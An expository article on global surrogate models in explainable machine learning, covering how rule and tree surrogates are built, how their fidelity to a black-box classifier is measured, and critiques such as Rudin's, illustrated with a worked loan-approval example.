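# Global surrogate models for explaining black-box classifiers: fidelity, coverage and overlapping explanation regions

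## What a global surrogate is and how one is built

A global surrogate is a readable model, such as a handful of rules or a small decision tree, that an analyst fits to the outputs of a classifier whose workings nobody can read. People then study the surrogate in place of the classifier. The method belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what models do, and is usually applied to tabular data such as loan applications, patient records and insurance policies. The people who want these explanations are often not engineers. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) consider judges and doctors, who need to know when to rely on a model and whether it is biased.

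If the surrogate and the classifier assign the same class to nearly every input, then what a reader learns from the surrogate should be nearly true of the classifier. How far this holds depends on how closely the two agree. A surrogate made of rules has a further problem, since two rules may apply to the same input and assign it different classes.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) defines a classifier as a function from inputs, each a list of feature values, to classes. It calls a classifier a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind the function and the output gives no clue to it. The method in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) only requires that the analyst can run the model on a chosen input and observe the output. It therefore works on a neural network, a random forest (which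 combines the predictions of many decision trees) or a program from an outside vendor.

An analyst can have less access than that. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish analysts who can query the black box at will from those who have only a fixed set of records of its past decisions, which may lack some of the features used to make them. They do not cover either limitation because they found too little published work on them.

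### Predicates, rules and regions

Suppose a lender's black box uses three yes/no features of each applicant: high income (I), low debt (D) and long employment (J). It approves the loan when at least two of the three hold and rejects it otherwise. The analyst who builds the surrogate does not know this rule and has only the approvals and rejections to go by.

A predicate is a test on one feature. Lakkaraju and Caruana write it as a feature, an operator and a value, as in "age is at least 50". In the loan example, "I" is a predicate, and so is "not D". A rule joins one or more predicates with "and" and attaches a class, as in "I and D: approve". The rule's region is the set of inputs that satisfy its condition. When the features are numbers, each predicate sets a threshold on one axis, so the region is a box. Adding a predicate to a rule can shrink its region but cannot enlarge it. The loan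 example has three yes/no features and therefore eight possible inputs. The region of "I: approve" contains four of them, and the region of "I and D: approve" contains two.

One way to build a classifier from rules is a decision set, an unordered collection of rules. A reader can interpret each rule on its own, but the regions that rules cover may overlap, and overlapping rules conflict if they assign different classes. Some inputs may also lie outside every region. A decision set therefore needs a way to choose between conflicting rules and a default class for inputs that no rule covers. Lakkaraju and Caruana choose the rule that agrees most often with the black box. Their default is the class that the black box most often assigns to the uncovered training inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes a narrower form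 for two classes, in which every rule assigns the positive class and all other inputs are negative, so overlapping rules cannot conflict.

A decision list puts the rules in a chain of "if", "else if" and "else". The first rule that applies determines the class, so ties never arise, and the final "else" supplies the default.

A decision tree sends each input through a sequence of tests to exactly one leaf, which carries a class. The regions of the leaves form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and leave no gaps. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) read each path from the root to a leaf as a rule whose condition is the conjunction of the tests along it, so a tree can be rewritten as a collection of rules.

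### The recipe

Building a surrogate takes four steps.

1. The analyst collects a set of inputs and puts some of them aside for the last step.
2. The analyst runs the black box on every input and records the class it assigns. The true outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, play no part.
3. A learning algorithm fits a readable model to these pairs of input and recorded class.
4. The analyst compares the surrogate with the black box on the inputs put aside.

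For classes, the usual measure in the last step is the agreement rate. Writing *b* for the black box, *g* for the surrogate and *X* for the held-out inputs, it is

$$\text{agreement}(g,b)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}[\,g(x)=b(x)\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two classes are the same and 0 if they differ. The inputs have to be new to the surrogate because a large enough tree can match the black box on every input it was grown from and still do badly elsewhere.

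The procedure is much the same across fields. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the fitting steps for a model that prices car insurance, where the outputs are numbers instead of classes. For step 3, Vidal and Ferry point out that existing algorithms for learning optimal trees, lists and sets would work if the analyst replaced the true labels with the black box's outputs. Some authors call this "oracle coaching", with the black box as the oracle.

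A global surrogate is trained on the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels, so its errors are disagreements with the classifier. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), for example, fits a shallow decision tree to the outputs of a classifier that labels the nodes of a graph. If the tree's rules disagree with the classifier about a node, the rules count as wrong, even if the classifier mislabeled that node.

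### Three choices the recipe leaves open

The analyst must choose the inputs used to build the surrogate. According to lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024), these can be either the black box's training data or a new data set. In a decision tree, real data run short quickly because each split divides them again, leaving very few cases in the lower branches. To avoid this, Bastani and colleagues fit a probability distribution to the available data and, before splitting each leaf, draw new inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to it. The black box then classifies these inputs.

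They compared the result with CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm, on classification tasks with real data, measuring each tree's F1 score against the black box (a number from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses). The score rose from 0.818 to 0.900 for a random forest on 97 prostate cancer records, but barely changed for a forest on 366 dermatology records, from 0.967 to 0.970. Fresh inputs helped in every comparison they report, though the gains varied widely. However, the distribution is a mixture of components that each treat the features as independent, so it can generate combinations that no real patient has, and the tree may then use splits on them.

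The analyst also has to choose the kind of readable model. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 methods on 67 benchmark data sets and found none that was best for every purpose. On the 39 classification data sets, inTrees, which produces a decision list, had the best average rank for agreement with the forest. Two kinds of decision tree that learn from the forest's outputs came next, one doing best on the data sets with the fewest variables and the other on those with the largest samples. inTrees does not follow the recipe, because it takes its candidate rules from inside the forest's own trees and chooses among them by their error on the true outcomes. An analyst who can see inside a model may therefore do better than one who can only query it, but a strict black box does not allow that access.

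Then there is the size limit. Vidal and Ferry write the general problem as

$$\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\; L(g,b)+\lambda R(g),$$

where *G* is the chosen family of readable models, *L* measures disagreement with the black box, *R* measures complexity (the number of rules, say, or the depth of a tree) and λ sets how much disagreement the analyst will accept for a simpler model. A hard cap does the same job more bluntly. Lakkaraju and Caruana let the user cap the number of rules and the number of predicates in a condition, on the ground that nobody can understand a tree with a hundred levels just because it is a tree. Mairhöfer and colleagues required each leaf to hold at least 10% of the training data, which allows about ten leaves and nine splits. In their simulated classification tasks most methods then used between five and nine tests. One method that picks an existing tree out of the forest,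 and so escapes the limit, used between 25 and 76.

It is unclear whether a global surrogate can be both accurate and easy to read. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), a position paper, argues that global rule models are often either too crude to be accurate or too complex to read. Vidal and Ferry describe "born-again trees", an algorithm that turns a forest into the smallest single tree with identical outputs on every input. The algorithm needs the forest's internal structure, and even the smallest such tree may be too large to read.

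### Local explanations and models trained on true labels

A local explanation explains why the black box produced one particular output, such as the rejection of an applicant. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) fits a readable model that mimics the black box only in the neighbourhood of a single input. The procedure is largely the same as the one above, except that the analyst generates inputs close to the case in question.

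A simple model is more likely to fit when it only has to explain the black box locally, but, as Bastani and colleagues observe, the user then has to check the explanation of every prediction separately. Collecting local explanations does not quite solve this. Lakkaraju and Caruana object that LIME, a well-known method of this kind, does not clearly specify which of its local models applies to which part of the input space. A global surrogate has to cover the whole space, so, according to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), it may smooth over regions where the black box behaves quite differently.

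A readable model trained on the true labels can look identical to a surrogate, but it describes something different. A tree trained on repayment records describes who repays, while a surrogate tree describes whom the black box approves. If the black box turns away a group of reliable borrowers, a good surrogate has to turn them away too. Guidotti and colleagues call training on the true labels "transparent box design" and treat it separately from explanation. Researchers disagree about whether to explain a black box or use a readable model instead. Bastani and colleagues say that readable models are often less accurate. Vidal and Ferry cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for the opposing view that an approximate surrogate adds a further layer of opacity and possible error, and they agree that readable models should come first where they perform well enough. However, someone who must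 audit a black box already in use needs a model of its decisions, which a model of repayment does not provide.

The two kinds of tree may still give similar outputs. Mairhöfer and colleagues trained one tree on the forest's outputs and another, with the same settings, on the true outcomes. Across three simulated classification tasks, these two trees had the best average ranks for agreement with the forest. In one task, reading digits from a faulty display with 17 irrelevant variables added, the tree trained on the true outcomes agreed with the forest more than any other method did. Presumably a forest that predicts well gives outputs close to the true outcomes, so a tree that approximates the true outcomes also approximates the forest. But on the 39 real data sets, the tree trained on the true outcomes was not among the top three methods.

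### The loan surrogate

Suppose 100 people apply to the lender. The analyst queries the black box on all of them and limits the surrogate to two rules with one predicate each. The resulting decision set has the rules "I: approve" and "not D: reject". The analyst does not know that, without the size limit, three rules would reproduce the black box exactly ("I and D: approve", "I and J: approve" and "D and J: approve", with reject as the default).

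| Applicants | Number | Black box approves | Black box rejects | Rules that apply | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and D | 40 | 40 | 0 | "I: approve" | approve |
| I without D | 15 | 5 | 10 | both | reject (tie-breaking rule) |
| D without I | 20 | 8 | 12 | none | reject (default) |
| Neither I nor D | 25 | 0 | 25 | "not D: reject" | reject |
| All | 100 | 53 | 47 | | |

The two rules overlap on the 15 applicants who have a high income but not low debt, and they conflict there because one approves and the other rejects. The tie-breaking rule chooses whichever rule agrees with the black box more often across its whole region. "I: approve" covers 55 applicants, of whom the black box approves 45, or 82%. "Not D: reject" covers 40, of whom the black box rejects 35, or 87.5%, so the surrogate applies "not D: reject" to the overlap.

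Neither rule applies to the 20 applicants who have low debt but not a high income. The black box rejects 12 of them and approves 8, so the default is reject. For simplicity, the example uses the same 100 applicants to settle the ties, set the default and count agreements. A real study would count agreements on a separate group.

Five of the 15 applicants in the overlap have long employment, and the black box approves them. A correct local explanation for any of them would be "I and J: approve". The surrogate matches the black box on 87 of the 100 applicants, but it rejects all five, and neither of its rules uses employment.

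## Fidelity: how far the surrogate agrees with the black box

The loan surrogate gives 87 of the 100 applicants the same class as the black box does. That number describes these 100 people, whereas someone who relies on the surrogate wants to know how often it will match the black box on future applicants. This is a probability, and it depends on where the applicants come from. If *P* is the distribution of inputs, then

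$$\text{fidelity}_P(g,b)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\,[\,g(x)=b(x)\,].$$

The agreement rate on held-out inputs estimates this probability if those inputs also come from *P*. *Fairwashing* (2019), a study of how a surrogate can make an unfair model look fair, uses the same rate and credits it to Craven and Shavlik, who extracted decision trees from neural networks in the 1990s.

Whether 87% is a good result depends partly on how easy the black box is to match. A surrogate that approved everyone would agree with the black box on 53 of the 100 applicants.

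### Kappa, F1 and R-squared

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two classifiers would reach by chance. The black box approves 53% of the applicants and the surrogate approves 40%. If both handed out their approvals at random at these rates, they would agree on 0.53 × 0.40 + 0.47 × 0.60 = 49.4% of applicants. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to full agreement that the surrogate covers:

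$$\kappa=\frac{0.87-0.494}{1-0.494}\approx 0.74.$$

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one class is rare. If a fraud detector flags 1% of payments, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 99% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

The F1 score measures agreement on one class at a time. For "approve", it combines precision (the share of the surrogate's approvals that the black box also approves) with recall (the share of the black box's approvals that the surrogate reproduces). The black box approves all 40 applicants whom the surrogate approves, so precision is 1. But it approves 53 applicants in total, so recall is 40/53, or 0.75, and the F1 score is 0.86. The calculation leaves out applicants whom both models reject, so easy agreement on a common class cannot inflate the score for a rare one.

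| Measure | Loan surrogate | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0 |
| F1 for "approve" | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| F1 for "reject" | 0.88 | 0 |

Precision and recall also show the direction of the disagreements, which the agreement rate and kappa do not. In all 13, the surrogate rejects someone whom the black box approves, so a reader who took the surrogate for the black box would think the lender stricter than it is. *Fairwashing* is about surrogates designed to mislead, which have high fidelity but a much smaller gap in approval rates between two groups than the black box has.

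Many black boxes compute a score, such as a probability of repayment, and then apply a threshold to it. Comparing only the classes throws away the distance from the threshold, so that scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "approve". If the analyst can see the scores, R-squared makes use of them:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_x\,(g(x)-b(x))^2}{\sum_x\,(b(x)-\bar b)^2},$$

where *g* and *b* now stand for scores and the bar marks the black box's average. It is 1 if the scores are identical and 0 if the surrogate does no better than always giving that average. *When stakes are high* (2020) uses it for surrogates of insurance models, and its preferred surrogate captured 90% of the variance on average over six data sets.

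A high R-squared does not guarantee that the classes match, because small errors can change the class of every input near the threshold. Rank correlation guarantees even less, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Petal-X* (2024), a paper on showing patients their cardiovascular risk, measures fidelity by Spearman's rank correlation. A surrogate that scored everyone 20 points too low would have a perfect rank correlation, but with a fixed threshold it might reject most of the people whom the black box approves.

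### Fidelity and accuracy on the true labels

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which a model gives the true label. A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it often cannot measure accuracy on them. It can still measure fidelity on anyone whose data it can run through the black box.

A surrogate's fidelity and its accuracy constrain each other only loosely. Suppose the black box is right about 90 of the 100 applicants and the surrogate disagrees with it on 13. If the black box is right about all 13, the surrogate is right about only 77 of the 100. If the 13 include all ten of the black box's mistakes, the surrogate is right about 97. In general, if the black box has accuracy *a* and the surrogate *s* on the same inputs, their agreement rate lies between *a* + *s* − 1 and 1 − |*a* − *s*|. A surrogate that is much more accurate than the black box is therefore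 a poor description of it.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on real data to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate reproduced the network's predictions well, with an R-squared of 0.92. But it predicted the actual costs with an R-squared of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs. This is one network on one data set, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but it shows that high fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate predicts well.

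In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) distinguish between extracting rules to understand a black box, which calls for fidelity, and extracting them to use as a readable predictor, which calls for accuracy. They observe that earlier work on tree ensembles compared methods by predictive performance and neglected fidelity. They also distinguish agreement in outputs from agreement in features, since an agreement rate does not measure whether the surrogate and the black box rely on the same features.

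### The same surrogate on different applicants

The loan surrogate's disagreements all fall in two of the four groups of applicants. If a larger share of applicants comes from those groups, the agreement rate drops, although neither model has changed. The table compares the original 100 applicants with 100 from an imagined new branch.

| Applicants | Agreement | Original 100 | New branch |
|---|---|---|---|
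| I and D | 100% | 40 | 20 |
| I without D | 67% | 15 | 30 |
| D without I | 60% | 20 | 40 |
| Neither I nor D | 100% | 25 | 10 |
| Total agreements | | 87 | 74 |

The figure of 74 assumes that long employment is as common within each group as before. In the two weak groups, the black box approves exactly the applicants with long employment, while the surrogate rejects everyone. If all 70 of the new branch's applicants in these groups had long employment, the models would agree on only 30 of the 100. If all eight possible inputs were equally common, they would agree on six of them, or 75%. Each figure is the surrogate's fidelity under a different distribution of inputs, so an agreement rate needs a stated distribution.

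Reporting agreement by group makes the problem visible. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) measures both the largest deviation of any group from the average and the average difference between groups. For the loan surrogate, the worst group is 27 points below the overall rate. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant gaps between groups of people for both local and global surrogates. The gaps persisted when the researchers oversampled the rarer class, so class imbalance does not seem to be the only cause. Another likely cause is that a dominant group skews the fit in its favor, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes as a problem with global models in general.

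Fidelity can also fall when inputs lie outside the models' training range. Eshbaugh trained a network and its linear surrogate on California housing data, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution. Within that range, the surrogate's R-squared against the network was about 0.65, but in the poorest tenth it was 0.289. Part of this drop may occur because R-squared divides the error by the spread of the network's outputs, which is presumably smaller for a narrow band of incomes. In the richest tenth, R-squared stayed near 0.65, but the surrogate predicted the true values better than the network did.

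The input distribution also matters when the analyst builds the surrogate. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolved rule sets to match neural networks on three medical data sets, first using data from real patients and then using inputs drawn at random from each feature's range. Random inputs gave less accurate rules in most comparisons. On one split of the breast cancer data, accuracy on real patients fell from 0.899 to 0.824. They attribute this to the rules imitating the network where it had seen little data and behaved erratically. Someone who wants to know how the network handles unusual inputs might still prefer those rules.

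### How many queries an estimate needs

An agreement rate from a sample is uncertain, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits by how much. If the analyst draws *n* inputs independently from *P*, the chance that the observed rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an estimate within 5 points at 95% confidence, the bound must be at most 0.05 when ε = 0.05, which requires *n* = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 740 queries. An estimate within 1 point needs about 18,400. With 100 queries the margin is almost 14 points, so the observed 87% would have been compatible with a true rate of 74% even if the loan applicants had been a fresh random sample.

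The bound is conservative because it holds for any true rate and any number of input features. If the true rate is near 87%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 5 points with about 175 queries. However, an analyst who tries 20 surrogates on the same held-out inputs and keeps the best needs about 1,340 queries to keep the bound's guarantee. Estimates for particular groups also require more applicants if the sample is random. Applicants with a high income but not low debt make up 15% of the total, so the analyst would need about 4,900 random applicants to get 740 of them. Sampling that group directly requires fewer applicants.

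No such sample can show that the models agree everywhere. If the analyst makes 740 queries and finds no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence, and those disagreements could include every applicant in a rare group. The sample also provides no evidence about inputs that never occur under *P*.

A claim that a surrogate agrees with the black box can mean three things. Agreement on a sample is a count, such as 87 of 100 inputs. Agreement under a distribution is a probability, which the count estimates. Equality on the whole input space means that the two models give every input the same class, so a single counterexample refutes it. Equality implies perfect agreement under every distribution, but models that agree perfectly under one distribution may still differ on inputs that have probability zero under it. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise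 that requires equality only on plausible inputs, such as those in regions where real data occur.

The loan example has only eight possible inputs, so eight queries are enough to check whether the surrogate equals the black box. With 30 yes/no features, there are more than a billion possible inputs. An analyst with access to the model's internals may be able to guarantee equality without trying every input, as with born-again trees. However, checking whether a given tree equals a tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

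### Fidelity and size

A larger surrogate can usually match the black box more closely. In the loan example, approving everyone takes no rules and gives 53 agreements. The single rule "I and D: approve", with reject as the default, gives 87, a gain of 34. This rule makes the same decisions as the two-rule surrogate, so no measure of fidelity can distinguish them. Adding "D and J: approve" to the single rule raises the count by 8 to 95, and then adding "I and J: approve" raises it by 5 to 100.

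Bonasera and Carrizosa argue that, because of this trade-off, comparing explanation methods at a single size is not enough. One method may be better with three rules and another with thirty. Bastani, Kim and Bastani avoided this problem in their comparison with CART by varying the number of nodes, and report higher fidelity for their own trees at every size. They also found that trees of 31 nodes did better than rule lists and decision sets. But the lists and sets required binned features, which turned 4 inputs into 28 on one control task, and Bastani and colleagues suspect that this caused overfitting. The result may therefore depend less on the form of the surrogate than on how its learner handles numerical features.

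In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from a large stroke trial and asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, to query each one and write a surrogate for it. These surrogates had a median of 128 terms and reproduced the models' log-odds (a rescaled probability) with a mean R-squared of 0.976. An analyst's 42-term surrogate reached 0.959, which is 0.017 lower with about a third as many terms. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, since the language model could also choose which terms to include, but it suggests that gaining the last few hundredths of fidelity can make a surrogate much harder to understand.

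Kodavanti and colleagues report much larger reductions in rule length. On the diabetes data, with networks trained on the central 95% of patients, adding an objective for brevity cut the average number of conditions from 197 to 10 and lowered accuracy from 0.721 to 0.713. On the heart disease data, the conditions fell from 117 to 5 with almost no change in accuracy. The shorter rules should be easier to read, but it is unclear how much fidelity they lost. The accuracies appear to be measured against the true labels, because the network itself scores only 0.726 on the diabetes data and would score 1 against its own outputs.

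How large a surrogate must be depends on the black box. *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023) tested four algorithms that split the input space and fit a simple model in each part. When features interacted smoothly, all four needed many parts to perform well, and the resulting trees were hard to interpret. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) always fits a tree of three levels, so the agreement rate measures how simple the black box is.

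### Comparing published figures

*Fidelity* has no single standard meaning. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that compare the outputs of a surrogate and a black box, using various measures of similarity or performance. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as a loss, so lower values are better, and for classification uses a distance between the two models' class probabilities. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) reports precision and F1 against the black box's classes, using F1 to capture errors and gaps in coverage together. A follow-up, *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026), adds a measure of how often rules for different classes apply to the same input, because such overlap can be common even when F1 is very high.

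A more serious difference is whether researchers compare the surrogate's predictions with the black box's or with the true labels. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules from neural networks and presents a "rule accuracy" of up to 94% as evidence of high fidelity. The networks have accuracies above 95%. If both figures are measured against the true labels, as the comparison suggests, and a network is right 95% of the time, the rules could agree with it on anything from 89% to 99% of inputs. In Kodavanti and colleagues' work on heart disease, one set of networks had an accuracy of 0.719 on patients with extreme values and the rules had 0.857, so they must have disagreed on at least 13.8% of those patients. Kodavanti and colleagues treat the higher accuracy as a sign that the rules generalize better. That may be true, but the gap also limits how well the rules can describe the networks.

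*Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026), a paper on training one model to copy another, reports classification error and fidelity error separately, and shows that one can fall while the other rises. At one setting of its method, the average classification error of three neural-network copies fell by 7 to 17%, while their average fidelity error rose by 4 to 8%.

Studies also use different inputs. Liu and Yang tested their surrogates on patients who joined the trial later, whereas *φ-Table* (2025) computes R-squared on the sample used to fit the surrogate, which tends to overstate its fidelity. *Bern2Edge* (2026) reports accuracy only for covered inputs. On a standard income data set, its compact rule sets covered 78 to 90% of test cases and were right on 86 to 87% of those. Larger sets covered 90 to 96%, with slightly lower accuracy. Leaving out uncovered inputs can change the result considerably.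 The loan surrogate agrees with the black box on 75 of the 80 applicants its rules cover, so its agreement rate would be 94% instead of 87%. Some studies also give figures for single rules, as State and colleagues do for the contrastive rules their system produces.

A fidelity score depends on the black box as well as the surrogate, even when the measure and inputs are the same. Liu and Yang's logistic regressions and neural networks predicted patients' outcomes about equally well, but the language model's surrogates had a mean R-squared of 0.995 for the regressions and 0.941 for the networks. For the networks, the average error in log-odds was 0.269, enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 57%. Müller and colleagues account for this variation by testing their method on 50 black boxes for each task.

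There is no agreed threshold for sufficient fidelity. *Petal-X* sensibly compares its surrogates with the printed charts that already approximate the same risk model, and judges their fidelity adequate by that standard. Most black boxes have no such accepted approximation, so the analyst has to decide how many wrong descriptions a reader can tolerate, and for which people.

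## Whether agreement on labels shows agreement on reasons

Suppose the lender's application form also asks whether the applicant has a savings account (S), and the black box ignores the answer. Among the 100 applicants, those with long employment happen to be exactly those with a savings account. As before, the rules "I and D: approve", "I and J: approve" and "D and J: approve", with reject as the default, reproduce every decision. A second surrogate that uses S in place of J also reproduces every decision, even though S has no effect on the black box.

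The difference matters to a rejected applicant who has a high income but neither low debt nor long employment. If they trusted the second surrogate, they might open a savings account and apply again, and the black box would reject them again. An analyst can find the mistake by querying both models. Of the 100 applicants, 35 have either a high income or low debt but not both. If the analyst changes only S for each of these 35, the second surrogate's output changes every time and the black box's output never does. Adding S raises the number of possible inputs from 8 to 16. The second surrogate is wrong on four of these, none of which occurs among the applicants.

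Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove the same point for numerical features. In their example, two features always have the same value. The black box tests whether the second is at least 0 and the surrogate tests whether the first is, so the surrogate has perfect fidelity under that distribution. Real features are rarely this closely related, but fidelity can remain nearly as high with a weaker correlation. If two of the 35 applicants had long employment but no savings account, the second surrogate would still match the black box on 98 of the 100.

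### External and internal fidelity

The agreement rate measures external fidelity, which is how often the surrogate and the black box give the same output. Internal fidelity means that the surrogate reaches its outputs in the same way as the black box. Researchers usually check this by testing whether the two models depend on the same features to a similar degree. Bonasera and Carrizosa trace the distinction to Messalas and colleagues and describe internal fidelity as hard to assess.

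One method is to rank the features by importance in each model and compare the rankings. Kendall's tau does this by looking at every pair of features. If there are no ties, it is

$$\tau=\frac{n_{\text{same}}-n_{\text{opposite}}}{n_{\text{same}}+n_{\text{opposite}}},$$

where the two counts are the pairs that the models rank in the same order and in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

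*Unifying VXAI* lists two alternatives. The first uses SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, and counts how many of the top few features the two models share. In the loan example, the black box depends on I, D and J, and the second surrogate on I, D and S, so they should share two of their top three. The other compares counterfactuals, which are changes to an input that would alter the output. The black box would approve the rejected applicant above with lower debt or longer employment, while the second surrogate would approve them with lower debt or a savings account.

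Importance scores are themselves explanations of the black box and can be wrong. Bonasera and Carrizosa warn that they can mislead when features are correlated, which is when internal fidelity is most in doubt. SHAP, for instance, needs the model's average output when some features are unknown. One version averages over people who match the applicant on the known features. J and S then carry the same information and get equal credit in both models. Any two models that agree on every applicant get identical scores, so this version cannot detect a difference that the agreement rate misses. Another version fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones. This version can distinguish J from S, but only by running the black box on combinations of features that no applicant has.

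An importance ranking also leaves out how a model uses each feature. A model that reversed every one of the black box's decisions could still have the same ranking. Internal fidelity measured this way is therefore useful only alongside external fidelity.

For random forests, Bonasera and Carrizosa propose two measures that need no importance scores. One is the share of trees that contain at least one of the surrogate's complete rules, and the other is the share that contain at least one of its tests. Both require access to the forest's structure, and the second is lenient. In their example, a tree counts as represented because it shares one test with a rule, even though the rule also has a test on a feature that the tree never uses.

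### How the choice of features changed users' trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether high-fidelity surrogates can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The task was to predict who would flee or commit a new crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions and asked them which of the 37 recorded features a model should use. Race and gender topped the list of features to leave out, while previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court topped the list to include. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the two features the students most wanted included. It was a readable set of nested if-then rules, so they could show it to some students and test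 whether people who knew how it worked would trust it. It classified 83% of held-out defendants correctly.

Next they fitted three surrogates to the classifier's outputs. They kept a feature out by removing every candidate rule that contained it, and brought one in by rewarding the fitting algorithm for including it. Then 41 of the 47 students each saw either the classifier itself or one of the surrogates, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

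| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the black box | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The black box itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The surrogates' fidelities differ by less than two points, so fidelity can hardly explain the differences in trust. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, even though the instructions warned that these were only correlational. With about ten students per version, the gap between 70% and 88% is roughly two people, but the gap between 10% and 70% is much harder to attribute to chance.

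Lakkaraju and Bastani also show when such a surrogate must exist. Let *L*(*g*, *b*) be the disagreement between the black box and its best surrogate of any kind. Let ε<sub>R</sub> be the disagreement between the black box and the best model, readable or not, whose features users would accept. Let ε<sub>A</sub> be the fidelity lost when a surrogate of that second model must also use only acceptable features. Then some acceptable surrogate disagrees with the original black box at a rate of at most

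$$L(g,b)+2\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_A.$$

ε<sub>R</sub> counts twice because the proof goes from the black box to the acceptable model and back. If the three quantities were 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the limit would be 3.5%, and anyone satisfied with 95% agreement could be misled. The quantities are small when the objectionable features can be reconstructed from others, as race may be from a zip code.

The third surrogate and the black box give 98.2% of defendants the same label. A model that worked like the surrogate would therefore produce nearly the same outcomes for each race as the model the students rejected. A set of rules that omits race does not show that the black box ignores race or that the outcomes are fair.

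The other six students could explore the black box interactively, for example by asking for separate rules for defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the black box. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the approach depends on the reader thinking of the right question.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogates cannot do what people want from them. Her argument has three premises:

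1. A surrogate either matches the black box perfectly or it does not.
2. If it does, people can use the surrogate and no longer need the black box.
3. If it does not, it is wrong about some inputs, and people cannot know when to trust it.

On this view, a perfect surrogate leaves no black box to explain, and an imperfect one does not explain it.

In the dilemma's first premise, "perfectly" has to mean that the surrogate agrees with the black box on the whole input space. The surrogate that uses savings accounts matches the black box on every applicant but still depends on the wrong feature. This cannot happen when two models agree on the whole input space, because changing a feature then changes both outputs or neither. Without this stricter meaning, a "perfect" surrogate may be no substitute for the black box when the mix of applicants changes.

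In support of the second premise, Rudin says that explanations cannot have perfect fidelity, because a black box with a perfect readable equivalent would itself be interpretable. This is partly a matter of definition. Nobody may know that a readable equivalent exists until someone finds it, for example with the born-again trees algorithm. The lender could then use it instead of the black box. An outside auditor cannot make that switch, and would find a perfect surrogate very useful for as long as the lender kept using the black box.

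Rudin argues that a surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong about the black box a tenth of the time, so people can trust neither model. But anyone with query access can run both models on an applicant and see whether their outputs match. The disagreements may also fall in recognizable groups. For example, all 13 errors of the two-rule loan surrogate are among the 35 applicants who have either high income or low debt but not both. A poor surrogate fails to show how the black box works, but it isn't evidence that the black box is inaccurate.

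However, a tenth may understate how often the surrogate and the black box differ in their reasons. The two-rule surrogate uses the rule "I: approve" to approve the 40 applicants with both a high income and low debt. The black box approves them too, but it rejects ten other people with a high income, so income alone cannot be its reason. The agreement rate still counts all 40 as successes.

Rudin makes the same point using COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The surrogate may therefore have suggested a dependence on race that did not exist, whereas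 the surrogates in the bail study hid one. Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

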